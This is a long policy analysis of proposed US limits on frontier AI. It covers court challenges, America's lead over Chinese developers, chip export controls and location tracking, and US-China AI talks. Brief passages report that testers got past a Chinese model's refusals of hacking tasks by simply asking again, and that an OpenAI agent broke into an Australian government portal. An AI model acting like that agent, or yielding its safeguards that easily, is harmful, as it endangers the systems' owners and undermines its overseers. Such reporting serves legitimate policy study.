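Training is the activity least like speech, because a company runs chips for weeks without communicating anything to anyone. A cap of 10^27 operations would apply equally to a model trained on poetry and a model trained on chemistry, so a court would probably call it content-neutral. A developer could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's special tax on ink and paper because it fell on a few large newspapers. AI developers arguably need compute as newspapers need ink, and a cap would also fall on a few large companies. The government could respond that the cap is meant to prevent harm, whereas Minnesota never claimed that ink was dangerous.

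### Permission, secrecy and compulsory reports

If a court treated training or release as speech, a licence would become a "prior restraint", a rule that requires permission before speaking. Courts can still uphold such a system if it has clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if the government has to justify each refusal. The Sanders–Casar bill's future department would need all four safeguards to be safe from a legal challenge on these grounds. An emergency order would face the same objection, but the government could defend it with evidence about a specific model's behaviour.

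A ban on publishing research about self-improving systems would be much harder to defend in court than a ban on running them. The Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, and Mark and Scher take from that case a test of "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning.

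Even rules that only require disclosure can restrict speech, because they compel companies to speak. xAI has challenged a California law that makes developers publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. He held that because the summaries help customers compare products, they were probably commercial speech, which gets less protection (The Volokh Conspiracy, *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, 2026). But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on 18 November. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). They had not ruled by 28 November (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*,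 2026).

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) advises legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. The Ninth Circuit once blocked a law that made online services give their opinion on the risks they posed to children. In November 2026 it let California require companies to report their direct greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked a requirement to report climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A frontier AI law is therefore more open to legal challenge where it makes developers publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, which are judgments, than where it asks for facts such as total compute or the date of a break-in. That requirement would probably be easier to defend if developers sent the assessments to officials in confidence.

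xAI also sued over Colorado's law against AI discrimination. A court order paused enforcement in April, but only after xAI, the Justice Department and the state had jointly asked to suspend deadlines in the case, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports. The pause therefore says little about whether such laws are constitutional.

### A hearing before the shutdown?

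The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process, which usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. To decide how much process a company deserves, judges weigh what it stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, and the government's reasons for acting quickly. The hearing normally comes before the government acts. In 1971 the Supreme Court held that Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault.

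In an emergency, courts may let the government act before holding a hearing. In 1908, the Supreme Court let Chicago's health inspectors destroy rotten food without a prior hearing because the owner could sue afterwards. Mark and Scher expect judges to treat a dangerous model the same way, which seems right if a hearing follows soon. Courts would probably uphold the FRONTIER Act's 45-day order because the developer could get a hearing within weeks. They would be less likely to uphold an order under the AI Kill Switch Act because it has no end date and stays in force while the company appeals.

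Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August partly because officials had skipped these steps. According to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*, she held that the government had retaliated against the company and denied it the notice it was due, and that the Pentagon had not followed its own procedures. She also doubted that officials really feared sabotage, since they were discussing sensitive work with Anthropic's Mythos model at the same time.

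But a company can wait a long time for a ruling. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's other designation. The court did not decide the case until September. In AI, five months is enough for a competitor to release a better model. Legion argued in its suit over the June directive that "competitive ground lost during a suspension cannot be regained", according to Thubron's *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*.

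A company refused a licence for a future training run has a weaker claim. Mark and Scher doubt that a developer has any property interest in a model that doesn't exist yet, though it may have spent a lot of money preparing. They also advise Congress to make licences expire, so that nobody can claim a permanent right to one.

A criminal ban raises another due process problem, because people must be able to tell what the law forbids. In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that applied to crimes with a "serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges could only guess which crimes those were. The Sanders–Casar bill's ban on anything that "could lead to" superintelligence has the same weakness. Adding a precise list of what is banned might fix this, since Judge Bernal accepted the loose phrase "high-level summary" in California's law because a precise list of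 required items came after it.

### Would the government have to pay?

The Fifth Amendment also requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If officials seized a model's weights and used them, the government would probably owe the developer a very large sum. If officials only stopped the developer from using the weights, a court would normally weigh the financial loss, investors' reasonable expectations, and the nature of the government's action when deciding whether compensation was due.

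The closest precedent is a wartime order from 1942, when the government closed gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to more urgent work. The owners demanded compensation, but in 1958 the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed them nothing. The Court has also held that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking that required compensation, which would help the government defend a two-year pause on training. A developer could answer that it had invested billions before any such law existed, but that argument gets weaker every month now that the heads of the leading companies are asking for limits.

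Forcing a company to publish trade secrets is riskier for the government. xAI claims that California's law takes its property by exposing its datasets. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that Judge Bernal found the claim too general, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published their dataset summaries without apparent difficulty. Developers would have a much better case against a law that made them publish their training methods in detail.

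A company that won a takings claim would usually get money, and the restriction would remain in force. Such claims therefore threaten the federal budget more than they threaten the limits.

### Drafting for the judge

Congress can avoid many of these disputes by naming each power in plain words. A statute should specify that an official may suspend a training run, internal use, sales to customers or the publication of weights. If it mentions only "deployment", a developer will argue that training is exempt, and a judge no longer has to defer to the agency's interpretation of the statute.

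The statute should also record the facts behind it. In the TikTok case, the justices gave weight to Congress's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users. A law on frontier models could cite the break-ins of 2026. Each order should add evidence about the model it restricts, such as test results and logs. That evidence would also help the government respond to a developer's claim that it had been singled out, as long as officials had applied the same standard to its competitors.

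A narrow scope would help the law withstand both free-speech and vagueness challenges. The law could combine a compute threshold with a short list of defined dangers, and expressly exempt academic papers and teaching. But Congress shouldn't narrow the law so far that officials have to prove a model is dangerous before they can act.

Congress could require a hearing within ten days of an emergency order, let the company go to court straight afterwards, and set a deadline for the judge to rule. A secret annex could protect details that would help hackers, so secrecy would not be a reason to delay the hearing.

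Courts are more likely to uphold an order or a pause that expires unless officials renew it with fresh evidence. A 90-day suspension, for example, is easier to defend than an indefinite one. Putting an expiry date on the whole statute is riskier, because a divided Congress may fail to renew a law that is still needed. Congress has let four of the Defense Production Act's seven original titles lapse, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

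## If the United States acts alone, does development move to China?

A limit that survives in court still binds only companies within reach of American law. If Washington stops OpenAI and Anthropic from training larger models, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI can carry on, and in a year or two the most capable model in the world might be Chinese. The United States would have given up the economic and military benefits of its lead, and the dangerous model would exist anyway. Congress couldn't inspect its developers, and they might publish the weights.

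The risk that development would move to China is the best argument against the United States acting alone. Its strength depends on how far behind Chinese developers are, and on whether they could keep up their pace without American models to learn from and American chips to train on. It hardly applies to incident reports and audits, which take some of a large developer's staff time but don't delay its next model.

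### How large is the lead?

In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models take an average of four months to match closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Epoch compared the models using an index that combines scores on many tests. For each day since January, it took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. The average lag rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one.

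Epoch compared open models with closed ones rather than Chinese models with American ones, but its result is still a rough guide to China's lag because Chinese companies made the best open models in this period. The best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored slightly higher than Qwen 3.6 Max, a closed model from Alibaba. Epoch thinks the true lag may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests and American laboratories don't release everything they have. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared public with private tests and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

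In July Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which tested two Chinese open-weight models on hacking. The stronger one, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best American models from four months earlier. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, it got about as far as a model from seven months earlier. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

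These tests cover only hacking, and the simulated network had no defenders. The American models that GLM-5.2 matched also predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large jumps in April. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

Later that month Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 had not yet done so. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by British and American government bodies, reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine. It never used one to take full control of the target, while the best American models did so with about 20.

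A US lead of four to eight months in released models fits most of the evidence, though nobody outside the companies knows the lead in unreleased ones. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reported that the federal centre put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind overall in April. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put the best open model six to seven months behind on hacking. Some people think the lead has gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding, but that skill covers only building the visible part of websites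 and apps.

### What a pause would do to it

Suppose the lead is six months and American progress stops completely. Let p be the pace of Chinese developers during the pause, as a fraction of the frontier's pace today. After t months,

lead = 6 − p × t

| Length of pause | Chinese pace unchanged (p = 1) | Chinese pace halved (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | US ahead by 3 months | US ahead by 4.5 months |
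| 6 months | Level | US ahead by 3 months |
| 12 months | China ahead by 6 months | Level |
| 24 months | China ahead by 18 months | China ahead by 6 months |

Dario Amodei has suggested waiting 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. One such wait would use up at most half of this lead. But each generation of models would require another wait, so two generations could use up the whole lead if developers did nothing useful in the meantime. A two-year pause would put China ahead unless Chinese progress slowed to about a quarter of its current pace.

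The formula probably overstates how much ground American companies would lose in a pause that covers only training, because they could make up much of it in the sudden jump that would probably follow the pause. It may understate the loss if AI starts to do most AI research, since a Chinese developer that reached that point first could then pull away.

A lead this short also weakens limits on release. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a comparable model six months later, an American ban on releasing a dangerous model delays public access by only six months. The safeguards on the Chinese models barely hindered AISI's testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, but the testers got around the refusals by asking again. A six-month delay would still help people who have to repair hospital software, so such a ban may be worth having.

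How bad it would be to fall behind depends on what one fears. A lead offers protection if the fear is that China will use a powerful model against the United States. For people who fear that nobody can control such a model, building it first offers no protection, and an American pause at least removes the nearest source of danger. But they also need China to stop before its developers reach the same point. Judging by the table, they would have about six months to arrange that, or a year if Chinese progress slowed to half its pace.

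### How much do Chinese developers copy?

A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a method known as distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tight chip controls, so it has an interest in making the accusation.

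Even if the figures are right, copying explains only part of China's progress. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, 16 million answers would total 16 billion tokens. Moonshot reported training its Kimi K2 model on about 15 trillion, roughly a thousand times as many. Copied answers are more useful late in training, when a model that has already been trained on most of the internet learns how to work through a task. The blogger thezvi takes a consistent view in *On Kimi K3*. He calls Kimi K3 "somewhat distilled" and thinks it is closer to the American frontier in the later stages of training than in the first.

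The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. This may be because American companies block most hacking requests in the versions they sell, which would leave a developer training on those models' answers with few good examples of hacking.

Copying helps a developer catch up with an existing model but helps much less in building a better one. If American companies stopped releasing new models, Chinese developers would lose new answers to copy and hints about which methods work. They would then probably slow down as they neared the level of the last American models. No one knows by how much, because they also do good research of their own.

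### The chip controls

Washington has more influence over chips. Exporters need a licence from BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, to send China advanced AI chips or servers that contain them. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that even before November the licence rules covered about 40 countries, as well as companies headquartered in China wherever they operate. BIS also claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, which in practice covers nearly all advanced chips.

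The controls are workable because so few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines TSMC needs to print extremely fine circuits. Nearly all the high-speed memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The Netherlands has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, so the factories that make Huawei's AI chips have to use older ones and produce fewer and weaker chips.

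Chinese developers have learned to work with fewer chips. If DeepSeek V4 was eight months behind the frontier in April 2026, it was about level with GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek used 9.7 × 10^24 operations to train V4 and that OpenAI used about seven times as many for GPT-5, though it calls the GPT-5 figure speculative. DeepSeek's run would have fallen just below the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. The chip shortage evidently limits the size of Chinese training runs, but it has not kept Chinese developers more than several months behind. The shortage would matter more during an American pause, because Chinese developers would then have to advance the frontier themselves, which usually takes more experiments than following someone else.

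But the US government hasn't applied the controls consistently. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, a chip one generation older than its Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records released in November, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

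An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. If all of Tencent's chips were H200s, they could perform 10^26 operations in

10^26 ÷ (150,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 1.7 million seconds, or about 19 days.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since said it halted H200 shipments to China. The licences are therefore better evidence of how quickly policy can change than of how much computing power China has. A president who paused American training while approving sales on that scale would help China overtake the United States.

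### Renting and smuggling

A Chinese company can train AI models on chips it rents. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly state whether the ban covered renting out computing time. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and that data centres there sold computing time to Chinese customers.

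Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries (BIS, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips would need more than ten years for 10^26 operations. Splitting a large run between several small sites shouldn't avoid the limit, because Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres count together if they are networked to operate as one.

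The rule also covers chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator needs permission if it starts using installed chips to provide this much power to Chinese companies. Operators that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". If a data centre won't share information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use.

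BIS will decide applications case by case, so an administration could approve rentals if it wanted to. The rule's effect also depends largely on whether suppliers can find out who is renting, since a Chinese company can rent through a Singapore firm that hides its owners. The rule still works by controlling the chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let Commerce license the remote access itself (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).

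The best-known case of suspected evasion is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer alleged to have helped supply restricted chips to China. Lau and colleagues, citing the *New York Times*, report that Commerce agents investigated the company for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign firms. By then the *Times* had reported that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive a Chinese intelligence asset.

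No court has found that Megaspeed smuggled anything, so the case is weak evidence of how many chips reach China. It is stronger evidence that enforcement is slow, because about a year passed between the referral to the Justice Department and the listing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers got between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Such a wide range suggests that people know little about where chips go after their first sale.

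### What Congress may add

Congress is close to tightening the controls by statute. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach three bills to the annual defence authorisation act, and that his was the last approval needed. Eastland relies on unnamed sources, and there was no final text or vote by early December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but in 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to have a similar chip provision removed.

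The AI OVERWATCH Act has changed a lot since a House committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. As introduced, it gave Congress 30 days' notice of certain chip licences for China and a chance to block them by joint resolution. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his version into the Senate's defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. The current version would forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Eastland says the sales ban would last at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent. In both accounts, the administration would apparently still decide whether to allow sales of the older H200.

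The MATCH Act covers the machines that make chips. American officials would first negotiate with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, and then impose controls on those countries' companies. Over ten years, these controls could matter more than any ban on chip sales, because they would slow China's efforts to make its own chips.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or some form of inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials would notice if a shipment meant for Malaysia ended up in Shenzhen.

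### How to locate a chip

One way to track a chip relies on the speed of light. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back, while the server times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so after a round trip of t milliseconds the chip can be no farther away than

d = 200 × t ÷ 2 km

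If a chip's reply reaches a server within 10 milliseconds of the server's request, the chip is within 1,000 km of the server. A slow network makes a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look closer. If the server is in Singapore, that radius includes peninsular Malaysia and most of Sumatra but no part of China. A reply from Beijing, about 4,500 km away, would take at least 45 milliseconds. A server in Hanoi would need a much stricter limit, close to one millisecond, because the Chinese border is less than 150 km away.

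The owner could cheat by extracting the key from the hardware, leaving the key near the server and moving the chip. Extracting the key from a well-designed chip is difficult, though a government could probably do it for some chips. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet, so officials would have to treat any chip that stops responding as a possible violation and send somebody to look. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip or what for, so a Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia would pass it.

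An industry group that includes Nvidia used to call chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Shortly before the Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report chips' locations for government audits. The announcement makes it hard to keep arguing that tracking is impossible. But software that runs on a customer's own servers may be easier to tamper with than a key in the hardware, and chips sold earlier may lack it.

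### Would American developers leave?

American companies would be unlikely to move to China, where the chip controls would apply to them too. Training in a friendlier country is more plausible, and current rules give companies considerable freedom to do so. The November rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if they report monthly. The rule also deleted the export classification that the Biden administration had created for model weights. Officials could still send a company a letter like the one Anthropic received, but no standing rule specifically controls the transfer of a finished model abroad.

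Congress could discourage companies from moving abroad by applying a limit to every company that is based in the United States or sells there, wherever its chips are. A developer could then escape the limit only by giving up both its American headquarters and its American customers. It would still need chips, and BIS could refuse to license chip exports to any country that took in such developers. Building a new site for 100,000 chips takes a year or more and needs a lot of electricity, so almost no developer would move because of a six-month pause. Under a permanent ban, however, companies could plan a move over years, and founders would have a reason to start abroad. Researchers can also leave much faster than companies can build new data centres, and they take their knowledge with them.

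### Do tighter controls help or hurt an agreement?

Supporters of tighter chip controls argue that Beijing has little reason to accept limits while it can hope to overtake the United States. With fewer chips, China would gain less from racing, and Washington could offer to ease the controls as part of a deal. A longer American lead would also make it safer for the United States to slow down first.

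Opponents answer that Chinese leaders see the controls as an attempt to keep China weak, and would see a limit on AI as a way to keep the country in second place. In July, Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The controls also give China a strong reason to build its own chip industry. If China succeeds, Washington loses both its leverage and its best way to estimate how many chips China has, and an agreement would depend on that estimate.

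Events in the autumn of 2025 offer some support for each side. In September BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half-owned by firms already on it. In October China announced broad export controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. In November the two governments suspended both measures for a year. The American pressure ended in a bargain, but on these two measures it mostly restored the situation of a few months earlier.

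Controls are more useful in a negotiation if the president can relax them. The United States could let an 18-month ban on Blackwell sales expire as part of a deal, but lifting a permanent ban would take a new act of Congress, which Beijing might reasonably doubt any president could deliver. Location checks are easier to reconcile with an agreement because they don't reduce legal sales to anyone and would still be useful once both sides had accepted limits.

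## What have Washington and Beijing agreed so far?

By early December 2026 the two governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. They had already agreed under President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says Trump and Xi Jinping have reached a similar understanding on other military decisions. These are all political commitments, which do not legally bind either government. None limits what a developer may train, use or release, so none would stop Chinese developers from continuing their work during an American pause.

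### Geneva and Lima

Officials from the two countries first met to discuss AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry chaired the talks with Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council. Both sides called the meeting "constructive" (Xu and Yang, *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation*, 2024). The Geopolitechs blog post *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI* found very little consensus and no agreement.

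According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* reports that a Chinese press release in August 2024 indicated there would be a second round, but the channel did not continue under the next US administration.

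When Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

The promise also required little of the United States, which had adopted the same policy on its own in 2022. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so either country can still use AI to detect incoming missiles or advise commanders. Neither can check what software the other has in its command centres. Scholars at CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, think a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and would rather the two sides agreed on red lines.

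### Two versions of the September deal

Trump and Xi revived the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026 by agreeing that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September, days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York for trade talks that also covered AI. The Americans proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

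Each government then published its own account of what the presidents had agreed. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and China's State Council released its account a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
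| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and the State Council continued to use "AI". The dispute over the name matters little while the two sides are only exchanging views, but a binding agreement would need a single definition.

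The bigger problem is that neither text defines an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that nobody has explained what each side would tell the other. If an American company's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network during a test, Chinese officials might mistake it for a deliberate attack, a danger that Tsinghua CISS also points to. Such a break-in is plausible, since an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June. A quick call from Washington might keep those officials from retaliating, if they believed the caller. But American officials can only pass on what they know, and no federal law written for frontier AI requires a developer to tell them.

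In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren suggest modeling such contacts on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces meet to discuss safety at sea. They conclude that talks like these last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But China called off the maritime meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Beijing could abandon an AI channel in the same way, probably when a misunderstanding would be especially dangerous.

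### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen understanding

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The September texts had not mentioned testing. Exchanging testing practices would not oblige either country to use them, or to hold back a model that fails a test. Bessent made no commitment to slow development, and he warned against "illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

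Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that later in the interview he described a narrower rule, that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

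The first version would apply to a drone that picks its own target, while the second might allow that drone if a general had ordered the operation. The first also seems inconsistent with the Pentagon's position in its dispute with Anthropic over fully autonomous weapons.

The word "involved" is also vague. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless their governments define which decisions must stay with humans. He added that China's army wants AI because it speeds up decisions.

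VOA reports that no written statement issued after the talks includes the understanding. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination to keep AI "always" under human control, but the account doesn't mention a deal on military decisions. On the same day, China, Russia and the United States published a joint declaration that a nuclear war "must never be fought", so the leaders were able to put a security promise in writing when they wanted to. For now, the evidence of an AI understanding is one American official's description of a private conversation. Even if Bessent's description is accurate, the rule would restrict how armed forces use AI, and developers could keep building more capable models.

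### Have the dialogue and the channel started?

Under both September texts, the next exchange was due by the end of November, but as of early December neither government appears to have announced a session of the dialogue. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so officials may count the presidents' conversation there as that exchange. They may also have met without announcing it.

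There is no public sign that the incident channel is operating either. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides still had to settle the details, and neither appears to have announced its opening since. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### China's position

China already regulates the release of AI more tightly than the United States does. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of swaying public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules also govern political content, requiring companies to uphold "core socialist values". But they exempt anyone who develops or uses AI without offering it to the Chinese public, so they don't restrict training runs or internal deployment.

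The State Council also wants AI to spread quickly. Its "Artificial Intelligence Plus" opinions of August 2025 set a target of more than 90% penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2030. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) lists the opinions among the documents guiding Beijing's technology policy.

Xi's phrase about human control appeared before the current talks, in the Global AI Governance Initiative that China published in October 2023. In the same document, China objects to exclusive clubs and to "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed the dialogue with the United States in September as an "important pathway" but wants the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway'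 for global governance*. None of these proposals includes a cap on training or a pause.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that when Dario Amodei called in September for companies to pace frontier AI development, Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as fearmongering meant to help the United States. Trump called such fears a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Beijing had some grounds for suspicion, because Amodei also argues that China must not become the dominant AI power. The tone had softened by the time Xi visited. Xi told Trump that the two countries had the "capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, but he did not offer to slow Chinese developers down.

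Chip controls add to the same suspicion. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its new rule on chips in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied and threatened countermeasures, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), Cui Fan, an economist at a Beijing university, says Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper, so his view is probably close to the official one. It also fairly describes Bessent's public position.

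Some prominent Chinese scientists would go much further than their government. In October 2025, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, signed an international statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Their signatures show that strict limits have some support among China's leading computer scientists, but not how many of their colleagues agree or whether Xi listens to them.

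Most Chinese specialists who write about the dialogue want something more modest. One expert quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and recommends comparing safety-testing methods, running exercises on AI accidents and agreeing how to communicate about incidents. Tsinghua CISS would start with keeping dangerous tools away from hackers and terrorists, a goal both governments share. Bessent has suggested much the same topics, along with AI agents that nobody can control. An agreement on these topics seems achievable, partly because it would require little of the leading developers on either side.

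### The American position

At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and the administration has asked the G20 to leave AI alone, Stan reports.

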